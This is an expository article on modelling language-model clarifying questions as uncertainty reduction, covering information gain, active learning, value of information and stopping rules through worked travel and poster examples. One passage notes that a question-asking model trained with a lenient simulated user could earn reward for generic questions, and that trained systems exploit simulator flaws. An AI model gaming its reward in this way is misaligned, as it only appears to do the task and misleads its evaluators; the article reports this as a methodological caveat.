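# Asking questions as uncertainty reduction: what this account of multi-turn dialogue with language models predicts, and how it is tested

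## What it means to treat a conversation as uncertainty reduction

People who ask a language model for help rarely state everything that affects the result. The model can guess what is missing or ask the user. One account of multi-turn dialogue describes this choice in terms of probability. The conversation starts with uncertainty about what the user wants, each answer changes that uncertainty, and the model should act once the burden of another question would outweigh its expected benefit. Researchers took the idea from statistics, control engineering and older work on spoken dialogue, and have applied it to language models since about 2023.

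### One request through the loop

Suppose a user writes, "Book me a flight to Boston on Friday," leaving open only the time of day (morning or evening) and the kind of ticket (the cheapest one or a direct flight). There are then four possible intents. An intent, written θ, is what the user actually wants, which the request states only in part. Suppose also that four users in five want the cheapest ticket and that mornings and evenings are equally popular. These figures give the model's starting belief, where a belief is a probability distribution over the possible intents, given the conversation so far.

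| Intent | Before any question | After the answer "evening" |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest, morning | 0.40 | 0 |
| Cheapest, evening | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Direct, morning | 0.10 | 0 |
| Direct, evening | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Entropy of the belief | 1.72 bits | 0.72 bits |

Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. For a belief b, it is −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), summed over the intents θ. Entropy is 1 bit when two intents are equally likely, 0.47 bits when they are split 90/10, and zero when one intent is certain.

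In this example, asking about the time of day would remove 1 bit of uncertainty. Asking about the kind of ticket would remove only 0.72 bits on average, because a guess of "cheapest" would already be right four times in five. An asker who wants to remove the most uncertainty therefore asks about the time. The user replies "evening", which rules out two intents and leaves the other two in their original ratio of four to one. This update follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each intent by the probability that a user with that intent would have given that answer, then rescales the results so that they total 1.

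The rule also covers careless answers. If one user in five names the wrong time of day, the reply "evening" lowers the entropy by only 0.28 bits instead of a full bit. Questions reduce uncertainty on average, but a surprising answer can increase it, for instance by turning a 90/10 belief into a 50/50 one.

Now the model has to ask again or act. The remaining 0.72 bits of uncertainty all concern the ticket. If the model is about to show a list of flights, it can put the cheap ones at the top and let the user scroll. If it is about to buy a non-refundable ticket, a one-in-five chance of error is probably too high. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, so the stopping rule, which decides when to stop asking, also needs some measure of how harmful a mistake would be and how burdensome another question would be.

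*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that implements this loop almost literally for shopping and film recommendation. The system starts with 300 candidate items, including the target, and bases their initial probabilities on how closely each item's text resembles the conversation so far. A language model proposes multiple-choice questions about the items' attributes. After each answer, the system deletes the items that contradict it and reweights the rest. It commits to an item when the best candidate has a probability of at least 0.8 and the entropy is below half its possible maximum, when only two candidates remain, or at the fifth turn. Four yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most sixteen items, so narrowing down 300 within the turn limit depends heavily on the opening message and the multiple-choice options.

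### Underspecified requests, ambiguous wording and simulated users

A request is underspecified when it leaves out information needed to determine what a good response would be, and ambiguous when its wording has more than one reading. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, found both among factual questions. "Who wins at the end of Friday Night Lights?" could refer to a film, a book or a television series, while "When did West Germany win the World Cup?" has only one reading but several correct answers. Words or names with several senses made up 48% of the ambiguities they classified in their question-answering data, and questions with several valid answers made up another 44%. The probabilistic account treats both as probability spread over several intents.

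A sentence with several possible readings may still leave little uncertainty, however, if one reading is much more likely than the others. Zhang and Choi give the example of "She's from Boston", which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but seldom does. They tested GPT-3 on factual questions with and without a clarifying question and answer, which another model had written after being given the possible readings. Clarification raised accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8% when every reading counted equally, but from 51.8% to 61.8% when readings were weighted by how often people had meant them. Guessing works better when one reading dominates, so a clarifying question adds less.

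Asking the user a question also cannot resolve every kind of uncertainty. If a model lacks the fact the user wants, clarifying the request will not supply it. Zhang and Choi therefore look for requests where the intent is unclear but the model has the knowledge to respond once the intent is clear.

Experimenters need to know the user's true intent to score any of this, and they usually don't know it when the users are real. Most of them use a user simulator, a language model that receives a hidden intent and plays the user. Ling and colleagues gave their simulator the target item and added a filter that stops it from revealing the item's name. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained their question-asking model with a strict simulator, which reveals details only when a question is specific and relevant. They explain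 that a more generous simulator could let the model earn its reward for generic questions.

The problem predates language models. In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) warned that training is extremely effective at exploiting inconsistencies in a simulated user, so a system can score very well on the simulator it trained with but do poorly in field trials. A simulator that makes the task too easy is one of several alternative explanations for good results in this field.

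### A standard, a recipe and a description

The statement that good dialogue reduces uncertainty about intent can mean three different things. It can be a standard for how an ideal asker would behave, given correct probabilities and unlimited computing power. It can be a method for engineers to implement, in which a system represents a belief about intent, scores questions against it, updates it after each answer, and stops asking according to a rule. Or it can be a description of models that already converse well, meaning that something in them works like a belief and that their questions follow from it. Discussions often conflate these claims, although evidence for one may provide little support for another.

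A language model that asks poor questions falls short of the standard but does not refute it. The standard can be evaluated through argument and through worked cases in which the probabilities are known exactly, so that one can check whether the asker who reduces uncertainty most also serves the user best. Suppose, in the flight example, that the airline lets passengers switch between morning and evening for free but charges heavily for a change to a direct flight. The question about the time still removes more entropy, but the question about the ticket protects the user from the expensive mistake. For this reason, many researchers prefer a standard based on the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the final outcome from acting after an answer instead of acting now.

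Researchers test the recipe by comparing systems. Ling and colleagues report higher success rates in fewer turns than the comparison methods on four sets of conversations. Deng and colleagues attached their trained question-asker to other models that carry out customer-service tasks with software tools. Success rates rose by 3.7% over the same models without it, and tasks took 0.3 more steps on average. These results give stronger reason to build such systems than to think that narrowing a belief produced the gain, since an exchange with the user adds information however the question was chosen.

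The recipe can also work while the description is false. In Ling and colleagues' system, the belief is a table of numbers that an ordinary program keeps outside the language model. The language model proposes and words the questions, which it could do without any belief about the user. Deng and colleagues use the model's own probabilities in training, rewarding a question by how much the exchange raises the probability that the model assigns to the text of the user's true goal. After training, the model writes its question without listing intents or computing an entropy. It may have learned to track what the user wants, or it may have learned a stock of questions that usually help with shop orders. We cannot tell which from the success rate alone. Conversely, a model that already tracked intents well might gain nothing from an external planner, in which case the recipe would fail even though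 the description was true.

The description has to be tested on the models themselves, by checking whether the probabilities that a model assigns to different intents shift after an answer as Bayes' rule requires, and whether its questions and its decisions to stop asking are consistent with those probabilities. Cruder measures of uncertainty have done badly so far. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 in simulated retail and telecom service. Two used the probabilities of the generated words, and one used the model's stated confidence. Their scores for separating successful runs from failed ones ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

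This is only weak evidence against the description. A model can be uncertain between two wordings of a sentence without being uncertain about what the user wants, so uncertainty about words is a poor measure of uncertainty about intent. The averages also covered whole conversations, which hides the change the account predicts, from high uncertainty early to low uncertainty later. Oh and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a flight-booking agent, which should ask questions while it is uncertain so that it can later book with confidence.

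### Where the idea comes from

The measure of a question's worth goes back to a 1956 paper in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, where the statistician Lindley proposed a way to measure the information an experiment provides. Lindley started from a probability distribution over an unknown quantity and used Claude Shannon's theory of information to measure how much an experiment could be expected to add to knowledge of that quantity. Dialogue researchers apply the same measure to questions, with the user's intent as the unknown quantity, and call it expected information gain. Lindley's purpose, unlike theirs, was "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". According to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024), José Bernardo first justified the measure in terms of decisions in 1979. An assistant that books flights does have to reach decisions, so its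 purpose does not match the one the measure was designed for.

Control engineers have studied how to reduce uncertainty through actions. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum founded the theory of dual control, which deals with a controller that must steer a system while learning how it behaves. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) applies this theory to robots among people and calls the approach active uncertainty reduction. In one of its examples, a self-driving car shares a highway with a human driver who may be attentive or distracted, and the car can move in ways that provoke a reaction that helps show which. The ideal controller in this theory probes people only as far as doing so improves its expected performance.

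Computing that ideal is infeasible in all but the simplest cases. Some engineers approximate the full planning problem, which leads the system to probe when probing is useful. Others add an explicit bonus for gathering information, though Hu and Fisac caution that its weight is hard to set and can make performance inconsistent. Ling and colleagues' planner uses such a bonus, weighting information gain at 0.2, with penalties of 0.1 for every turn and 0.5 for a wrong commitment.

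In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied similar reasoning to office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* listed twelve principles for programs that share control with their users. These include considering uncertainty about the user's goals and using dialogue to resolve the key uncertainties, while taking into account the burden of bothering people needlessly. The paper's test case, LookOut, read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in a middle range, and opened the calendar or drafted an appointment when it was high.

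Designers of spoken dialogue systems had a more pressing source of uncertainty, because speech recognisers got 15% to 30% of words wrong in many everyday settings. Young and colleagues believe that Stephen Pulman, in 1996, was the first to call for representing uncertainty explicitly in dialogue. *Spoken Dialog Management for Robots* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000) then made the user's intentions, rather than the system's own condition, the hidden state that the system has to infer. The mathematical framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models a sequence of decisions in which the decision-maker never sees the true state and has to act on a belief about it.

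These systems usually received no reward for gaining information. In one typical set-up, a successful dialogue scored 20 points minus its length in turns, so a question was worth asking only if it raised the chance of success enough to justify the extra turn. The systems' record fits what the account would predict. In a 2010 trial with members of the public calling for Pittsburgh bus times, a hand-coded system did slightly better when the recogniser made few errors, and two POMDP systems did better when it made many. The main obstacle was scale, since even a moderately sized system could have more than ten billion states. Designers also had to fix the list of possible goals in advance.

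Language models loosened that restriction, since they can propose interpretations and questions for requests that no designer foresaw. Zhang and Choi published an early version in November 2023, which divides the task into when to ask, what to ask and how to use the answer. To decide when to ask, their method, Intent-Sim, simulates several exchanges between user and assistant and uses them to estimate the entropy over intents. When the system could ask about only 10% of the requests, choosing them with Intent-Sim gave twice the improvement of choosing them at random. It was the best of the methods they compared in four of six combinations of model and task. The main source of uncertainty also changed, from speech the system might mishear to details the user left out, since a language model usually has the user's exact words. No fixed list covers those omissions, and Deng and colleagues note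 that an exact calculation over all possible goals and answers is infeasible. Current systems therefore use a short list of candidates, a sample of possible intents or a reward that stands in for the full calculation.

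## Choosing the question that is expected to tell most

An asker has to compare questions before it knows the answers. The usual measure is expected information gain (EIG), the drop in entropy that a question should bring, averaged over its possible answers. EIG can be calculated from the intents or from the answers. Both calculations give the same number, but the one from the answers makes it easier to see why some questions with very uncertain answers reveal almost nothing.

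### Two forms of one quantity

Let b(θ) be the asker's belief. For a given question q, let p(a | θ) be the probability that a user with intent θ gives the answer a, and let p(a) be the overall probability of that answer, averaged over the belief. H stands for entropy. The first form is

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σₐ p(a) H(θ | a)

Here H(θ) is the entropy before the question and H(θ | a) is the entropy left after answer a. The asker goes through the possible answers, works out the updated belief for each, and averages the remaining entropies according to how likely each answer is. The second form is

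EIG(q) = H(a) − Σ_θ b(θ) H(a | θ)

H(a) measures how unpredictable the answer is. H(a | θ) measures how unpredictable it would still be if the asker already knew the intent. The difference is the unpredictability that comes from not knowing what the user wants, and the asker can learn about the intent only from that part.

The two forms are equal because of Bayes' rule, which can be written as

p(θ | a) / b(θ) = p(a | θ) / p(a)

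We take the logarithm of both sides and average over all pairs of intent and answer, weighting each pair by its probability b(θ) p(a | θ). On the left, −log b(θ) averages to H(θ), and log p(θ | a) averages to minus the entropy expected after the answer, which gives the first form. On the right, −log p(a) averages to H(a), and log p(a | θ) averages to minus the expected entropy of the answer given the intent, which gives the second. This quantity is the mutual information between intent and answer. It lies between 0 and H(a), so a yes-or-no question gains at most 1 bit and a question with n possible answers at most log₂ n bits.

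The proof assumes a single consistent set of probabilities, which a language model may not supply. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) point out in *BED-LLM* that generating an intent and then an answer generally implies different joint probabilities from generating the answer first. The best question can then depend on which of the two formulas is used.

### Eight possible flights

Suppose the user from the earlier flight example also hasn't said whether they want to check a bag, which doubles the four possible intents to eight. If all eight are equally likely, the assistant's belief about the user's intent has an entropy of 3 bits. The assistant is considering three questions. The last one uses the airline's fare names, "Light" without a checked bag and "Classic" with one, which one traveller in five mixes up.

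| Question | Entropy of the answer | Expected entropy of the answer once the intent is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Morning or evening?" | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| "Is it the cheapest morning flight, with no checked bag?" | 0.54 bits | 0 | 0.54 bits |
| "Light fare or Classic fare?" | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

"Morning or evening?" divides the eight intents four against four, and either answer leaves four equally likely intents, with an entropy of 2 bits. The question about one particular flight divides them one against seven. A "yes" would identify the intent, but it comes only one time in eight. A "no" leaves seven intents, with an entropy of 2.81 bits. The average remaining entropy is 2.46 bits, so the gain is 0.54 bits.

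The fare question also splits the intents into two groups of four, but one traveller in five answers it wrongly and, as with the careless answers about the time of day, this cuts the gain to 0.28 bits. After the reply "Light", each of the four intents without a bag has a probability of 0.2 and each of the four with a bag still has 0.05, which leaves an entropy of 2.72 bits.

An asker that chose the question with the most unpredictable answer would rate the fare question as highly as the question about the time. It would also prefer the fare question to the one about a particular flight, which yields almost twice as much information. Some of the unpredictability comes from the way people answer rather than from ignorance about the user. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game about famous people. In their made-up figures, the question of whether the person prefers thrash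 metal to death metal has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits but yields only 0.01 bits of information, because the answer would be almost as uncertain if the asker knew who the person was.

Repeating a noisy question may not help. If the wrong answers are independent slips, asking about the fare a second time adds another 0.18 bits. If the traveller has misunderstood the fare names, they will give the same wrong answer again, which adds nothing. "Will you check a bag?" is about the same thing and would gain the full bit from a traveller who understands it. The gain depends on a question's wording as well as its subject.

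### What active learning contributes

These formulas came to be used with language models largely through active learning, in which a learner chooses which data to have labelled. A typical learner has thousands of unlabelled images and a limited budget for paying people to label them. Here the image is the question, the label is the answer, and the unknown quantity is the parameters, or weights, of the learner's model. Bayesian experimental design is the broader practice of choosing experiments, or questions, by the information they are expected to yield under a probability model.

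Under uncertainty sampling, the simplest rule, the learner requests the label it finds hardest to predict. As *Active Learning of Linear Embeddings for Gaussian Processes* (2013) notes, this rule keeps the first term of the second formula, H(a), and drops the other term. Dropping it does no harm if all labels are equally noisy, because the second term is then the same for every candidate. If some inputs are noisier than others, the learner can use up its label requests on ambiguous images that labellers disagree about.

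In 1992 David MacKay set out objectives that measure how much information a label is expected to provide about the model's parameters, its predictions in a region of interest, or which of two competing models is right. He warned that all of them assume the truth is among the hypotheses under consideration. An assistant has the same weakness when its list of possible intents does not include the real one.

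MacKay's approach was hard to apply to large models because it required computing the entropy of a belief over a great many parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by using the second formula. The entropy of a yes-or-no label is easy to compute, and the learner no longer has to update its belief separately for every candidate input and every possible label. The method picks inputs where the model as a whole is uncertain but each plausible setting of its parameters gives a confident answer. This happens only when the settings disagree, hence the name Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD).

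Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD against eight other methods. On one artificial data set, which had a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, a method that used only the first term did badly. So did a committee method that counted the votes of sampled hypotheses regardless of each vote's confidence. On many of the real data sets, the first-term method did as well as BALD, which the team took as a sign that those data contained little noise. The second term therefore matters most where answers vary in reliability, as people's answers often do.

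An experiment by Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, comes closer to questioning people. Their program asked simulated people to choose between pairs of lotteries, in order to identify which of four economic theories described each person. The choices were partly random. Across 1,000 simulated people, uncertainty sampling identified the right theory significantly less often than questions picked at random, while information gain did so more often.

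Another weakness of BALD is that it values all information about the parameters equally. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example, in which a learner wants to predict a curve between 0 and 1 but measures it at points farther and farther away. In the limit, the learner gains infinite information about the curve but none about the part it wants to predict. The problem also appeared in an experiment where BALD chose inputs from pools of different sizes. Larger pools contained more obscure inputs, which BALD picked, and its predictions became less accurate.

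Their alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), uses the same formula for a different unknown quantity. It measures how much a label should reduce uncertainty about the prediction for a randomly drawn input of the kind the model will have to handle. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that EPIG often led to better predictions than BALD, especially when the pool contained many irrelevant inputs. In conversation, the equivalent is to define intents only as finely as the response requires. If the assistant cannot choose the aircraft but its intents distinguish travellers by their favourite one, a question about that preference would score well even though the answer cannot improve the booking.

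### From labelled data to a person's answers

The formula and the warnings about noise and irrelevant information also apply to conversation, but other parts of active learning apply less well.

In most conversations the model's weights stay fixed, and the unknown is what the user wants. An active learner may collect hundreds of labels, which gradually correct a poor starting belief, but an assistant may get only two or three answers, so its assumptions about what people usually want affect both its questions and its final guess. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) sets those assumptions aside and treats every solution that meets the stated requirements as equally likely, because a language model's preferences may not match the user's. This protects people with unusual wishes, but it discards what the model knows about common ones.

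An active learner usually chooses from a fixed pool of inputs, but a conversational asker can say anything and cannot score every possible sentence. Usually the language model itself first proposes a few questions, and the asker can choose a good one only if the model has proposed one. Answers are also open-ended. "After work", "the late one" and "not before six" may all mean "evening", and an asker that treated them as three separate answers would overestimate how unpredictable the reply was. The second term would cancel this excess if the asker estimated it accurately, but an asker that assumes a single certain answer for each intent sets that term to zero, so the excess remains.

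The largest difference is that answers come from a person with their own goals. A shopper may name a budget below the real limit, expecting the shop to push it up. If the asker knows about this habit, it can account for it in p(a | θ) and still learn from the answer. Otherwise, it will become confident about the wrong intent. People also volunteer information that the question didn't ask for. In the flight example, the reply "Evening, and I only have a backpack" settles two of the three open matters, although the question covered only one. Kobalczyk and colleagues assume that the user answers truthfully and that each intent has only one correct answer. They acknowledge that people make mistakes or say "I don't know", but leave this out of their model for simplicity.

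### When it is enough to choose one question at a time

So far the asker has picked the best next question without planning the ones after it, which is called greedy selection. In the flight example no plan could do better, because the three questions about the time, the ticket and the bag gain 1 bit each, the most a yes-or-no question can gain. In general, finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The best plan is also hard to approximate closely. It therefore matters how much an asker loses by being greedy.

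*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives a condition that limits the loss. A measure of progress is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of a question never grows as answers come in. In symbols, Δ(q | ψ) ≥ Δ(q | ψ′) whenever the answers in ψ′ include all those in ψ, where Δ(q | ψ) is the progress expected from asking q after receiving the answers ψ. If the expected benefit is also never negative, a greedy asker with k questions makes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected progress of the best plan with k questions. With 2k questions, it makes at least 86% of that progress.

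Entropy does not always satisfy this condition. If one traveller in twenty brings an animal, asking whether the animal will travel in the cabin or the hold gains at most 0.34 bits at the start, but up to a full bit once the user has mentioned a dog. Golovin and Krause proved the property for a related measure, the share of the initial probability that the answers have ruled out, assuming that answers are always correct. For yes-or-no questions under that assumption, the most even split scores highest on both measures, so a greedy asker chooses the same questions with either one.

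Golovin and Krause gave a guarantee for the number of questions needed. They first claimed that a greedy method would reach a target value Q at no more than 1 + ln Q times the lowest possible expected cost. After other researchers found a flaw in the proof, they replaced the factor with its square. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) disproved both versions using a problem with four items and Q = 1. Both formulas imply that greedy selection is optimal in this case, but its expected cost is at least 15% higher than the best plan's. A computer search found another problem with a gap of 30%. A weaker bound of 4(1 + ln Q), from *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022), still holds. Greedy questioning therefore avoids the worst failures when returns diminish, but the bounds are too loose to predict much about a conversation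 of three or four turns.

Greedy selection can fail badly when questions are useful only together. Suppose a user wants a file restored from one of two backup drives, A and B, and knows the number on the drive's label. The office recently swapped the labels, and the user's notes may follow the old scheme or the new one. All four combinations of number and scheme are equally likely.

| Labelling scheme | Number in the user's notes | Drive with the file |
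|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | A |
| Old | 2 | B |
| New | 1 | B |
| New | 2 | A |

The question "Do your notes use the old labels or the new ones?" gives no information about the drive by itself, since A and B remain equally likely after either answer. The same is true of "Is it number 1 or number 2?", but the two answers together identify the drive with certainty. A third question, whether the file was large, gives 0.28 bits about the drive, because its answer points to the right one 80% of the time. A greedy asker with two questions left asks this one first, and then neither label question alone gives any further information. It therefore restores the wrong drive one time in five, while an asker that plans two steps ahead asks both label questions and always restores the right one.

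This is a small version of a counterexample by Golovin and colleagues. In their version, a preliminary test gives no information about which class is correct but makes every later test decisive. With 1,024 classes, the good plan needs 11 tests and a greedy one needs more than 500 on average. Choosing greedily by the value of information fails in the same way, because no single answer changes the decision. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) shows that a greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly when the value of a set of tests together is far more than the sum of their separate values.

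One fix is to measure entropy over all four combinations in the table. Each label question then gains 1 bit out of 2, so a greedy asker has a reason to ask both. But this brings back the problem EPIG was meant to solve, because the asker now also values details that don't affect the action. Golovin and colleagues proposed a compromise that counts pairs of possibilities requiring different actions and scores a question by how many pairs it separates. The backup example has four such pairs, and asking about the labelling scheme leaves only one, so the question scores well even though the answer gives no information about the drive. This measure does have diminishing returns. Another approach is to look several turns ahead, as Ling and colleagues' planner does with a tree search that uses information gain to decide which questions to explore first.

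Noise can also mislead a greedy asker. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy selection gains close to the maximum information, even when repeating a test gives the same wrong result, provided that the underlying outcomes remain distinct enough despite the noise. Otherwise, greedy selection can fail to pick informative tests.

How much greedy selection loses probably depends on the kind of conversation. Technical support involves many preparatory questions, such as which version of a program the user has. When someone is choosing a film or a flight, most answers are useful on their own, so greedy selection should lose little.

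### What the rule predicts about questions

An asker that maximises information gain should choose questions that split the remaining possibilities evenly by probability, regardless of how many options fall on each side. Small departures from an even split reduce the gain only slightly. With eight equally likely intents and reliable answers, an even split gains 1 bit, a three-to-five split 0.95 and a two-to-six split 0.81. An experimenter testing whether a model follows this rule therefore has to offer it clearly lopsided alternatives, since a preference between nearly even questions reveals very little.

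The best question should also change when the starting odds change. Suppose half of all travellers want the cheapest morning flight without a bag, and the other seven combinations share the remaining half equally. Asking about that particular flight now gains 1 bit, up from 0.54, while "Morning or evening?" drops from 1 bit to 0.86. The better question is now the one about the particular flight, although the request and the list of options are the same. Kobalczyk and colleagues' method would not make this switch, because it gives all compatible solutions equal weight. This prediction is especially useful for testing models, because an assistant working from a stock list of sensible travel questions would have no reason to change its question either.

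Earlier answers should affect later questions. At a minimum, the asker should not ask about something the user has already settled, because the gain would be zero. Adapting beyond that helps only in some tasks. In the eight-flight example, a fixed list of three questions does as well as any adaptive strategy. But when the task is to find a user's spending limit among sixteen price bands, an adaptive asker can halve the range each time and finish in four yes-or-no questions, whereas a list written in advance has to include all fifteen boundaries to be sure of finding the band. Golovin and Krause use a problem of this kind to show that the advantage of adapting grows almost in proportion to the number of options. The flight task would therefore not reveal that a model asks the same questions whatever the user says, though such a model would do very badly in the price task.

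Finally, the asker should avoid questions that the user cannot answer. Suppose a question divides the eight intents evenly, but half of all users say "I don't know", whatever their intent. The answer has an entropy of 1.5 bits, more than the 1-bit maximum for a question with only two possible answers, yet the gain is only 0.5 bits. A question that splits the intents two to six is better if everyone can answer it, because it gains 0.81 bits. To choose well, a model needs some idea of what the user is likely to know as well as what they might want. A traveller can usually say whether they will bring a suitcase, but may have no idea which fare class allows it.

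## When a question is worth asking

Information gain ranks questions, but it doesn't measure whether even the best one is worth the user's time. That depends on what the assistant would do differently with the answer. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) covers when a decision-maker should pay for an experiment before choosing. In 1966 Ronald Howard applied the same reasoning to a company bidding for a contract, and calculated how much it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid.

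### What an answer is worth

The value of information (VoI) of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σₐ p(a) maxₓ E[U(x, θ) | a] − maxₓ E[U(x, θ)]

Here x is an action, U(x, θ) is how good that action would be for a user with intent θ, and E is the average over the asker's belief. The second term is the expected U of the best action now. For the first term, the asker finds the best action after each possible answer and averages the expected U of these actions, weighting each answer by its probability. A question is worth asking if its VoI is higher than its cost.

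Suppose a user asks an assistant for a street-party poster without naming a language or a font. Nine in ten such users want English and the tenth wants Spanish. Four fonts are equally likely to be the one the user wants. A poster in the wrong language is useless and lowers the user's utility by 1 unit, while the wrong font lowers it by only 0.04.

| Question | Information gain | Chance that a guess is wrong | Loss if wrong | VoI | VoI minus a question cost of 0.05 |
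|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which font?" | 2 bits | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| "Which language?" | 0.47 bits | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.05 |

Only the language question is worth asking. The font question removes more than four times as much uncertainty, so an asker that chooses questions by information gain asks it first. But a wrong font does so little harm that asking about it causes more trouble than it prevents.

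The best choice changes again if the user can send back a poster in the wrong language and get a new one, with a loss of 0.20 in time and annoyance. Guessing English then has an expected loss of 0.02, less than the 0.05 lost by asking, so the assistant should make the poster at once, even though its belief and the entropy are the same as before. This assumes that the user notices every mistake in time. If the user missed more than three mistakes in eight, asking about the language would again be the better choice.

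### When to stop

When one question would resolve all the remaining uncertainty, the stopping rule is a confidence threshold. If the best guess is right with probability p, a mistake carries a penalty L and a question carries a penalty c, asking is worthwhile when (1 − p)L > c. With c = 0.05, an assistant should ask unless it is at least 95% sure when L = 1, 99.5% sure when L = 10, and 75% sure when the user can fix the mistake, which lowers L to 0.20. No single cut-off for probability or entropy suits all three cases. The 0.8 cut-off in Ling and colleagues' planner would suit tasks where the penalty for a question is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake.

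With several open matters, the asker also has to consider later questions. If V(b) is the value of holding belief b and acting as well as possible from then on, then

V(b) = max { maxₓ E[U(x, θ)], max_q [ Σₐ p(a) V(bₐ) − c(q) ] }

where bₐ is the belief after answer a. The asker stops when the first option, acting now, is at least as good as the second. Computing V exactly is rarely feasible, so most systems assume that they will act right after the next answer. With correct probabilities, this one-step rule can err only by stopping too early. If one question followed by action beats immediate action, the best plan must also start with a question. In the example of the swapped backup labels, a one-step asker with only the two label questions available would ask neither and restore the wrong drive half the time.

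A series of questions also cannot be worth more than complete knowledge of the intent, which is what Howard's clairvoyant provides. In the original poster example, without corrections, complete knowledge is worth 0.13. If asking a single question takes away more value than that, the assistant should ask nothing, however well it can plan.

### Why free information cannot hurt on average

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by collecting free information before a decision. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Leonard Savage had proved a form of this result in 1954, and that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

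The proof rests on the shape of a curve. For a fixed action x, the expected utility Σ b(θ)U(x, θ) is a straight-line function of the belief b. An asker that takes the best action always gets the highest of these lines, and the highest of several straight lines forms a convex curve, one that never bends downwards. Call its height W(b). Under Bayes' rule, the possible updated beliefs, weighted by how likely each answer is, average out to the current belief. Jensen's inequality says that the average height of a convex curve at several points is at least its height at the average point, so

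Σₐ p(a) W(bₐ) ≥ W(b)

The left side is the value of acting after the answer and the right side is the value of acting now, so VoI is never negative.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the result by comparing it to taxes. A government that chooses the best tax scheme for each state separately will do at least as well, by its own measure, as one that applies a single scheme everywhere, because it could choose the same scheme for every state. Likewise, an asker can always ignore an answer. They add that the theorem concerns expectations, so a particular piece of information may still mislead.

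VoI is zero when the same action is best after every answer, even if the answers are informative. Suppose the assistant asks whether the local Spanish club is helping with the party. One user in five says yes, and 40% of those users want the poster in Spanish, compared with 2.5% of the others. The answer provides 0.14 bits of information about the language, but English is the better guess after either answer, so the answer has no value for that decision.

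### When the assumptions fail

Good's theorem requires the asker to update correctly and then choose the best action. Suppose the assistant overreacts to the answer about the Spanish club and switches to Spanish whenever the user says yes. It will be wrong for the 12% of users who say yes but want English and the 2% who say no but want Spanish, so the free question raises the expected loss from 0.10 to 0.14. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that mere uncertainty about whether one will update correctly can make it rational to refuse free, relevant information. An assistant that uses answers badly may therefore do better by asking fewer questions.

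Asking must also leave the options unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry and proves it is dry by lighting it. In conversation, the cheap seats may sell out before the user replies, or the user may get tired of questions and leave. The asker can still use VoI if it subtracts these losses from the question's value.

Other exceptions depend on disputed views about evidence and belief. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with no markings and sixty possible hand positions, where a glance rules out all but the true position and its two neighbours. If the hand is at an odd number, two of the three remaining positions are even, and vice versa. Someone who looks but cannot tell exactly which evidence they received will therefore pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that is certain to lose. This is less of a worry with typed answers, because the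 assistant has the exact words. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) examines a conflict between the principle that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence and the view that rational people may have imprecise beliefs. An assistant with only a rough idea of what users want might face that conflict. But for most assistants, the practical concerns are poor updating and the burden of asking.

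### REVOIR

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present REVOIR, an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of acting at every turn. They model the conversation as an assistance game, a framework from 2016 in which the user and the assistant share a reward but only the user knows the intent that determines it. The reward is the quality of the final result minus a penalty for the user's effort, such as reading questions and writing replies. Quality can vary by degrees, so the assistant does not always need to identify the exact intent. Once the designers choose a model of how users reply, the game becomes a POMDP, the same kind of problem that the older spoken dialogue systems faced.

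REVOIR approximates the solution with a language model in four steps:

1. The model lists possible intents, five of them in the question-answering task, and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. The ratings, rescaled to total 1, serve as the belief. The team calls this weighted list a set of particles.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each intent. The weighted average, minus costs, is the value of acting.
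3. The model proposes five questions. For each one, it writes the reply that a user with each intent would give, updates the belief, drafts a new answer and scores it. The best average after costs is the value of asking.
4. REVOIR asks only if the value of asking is higher.

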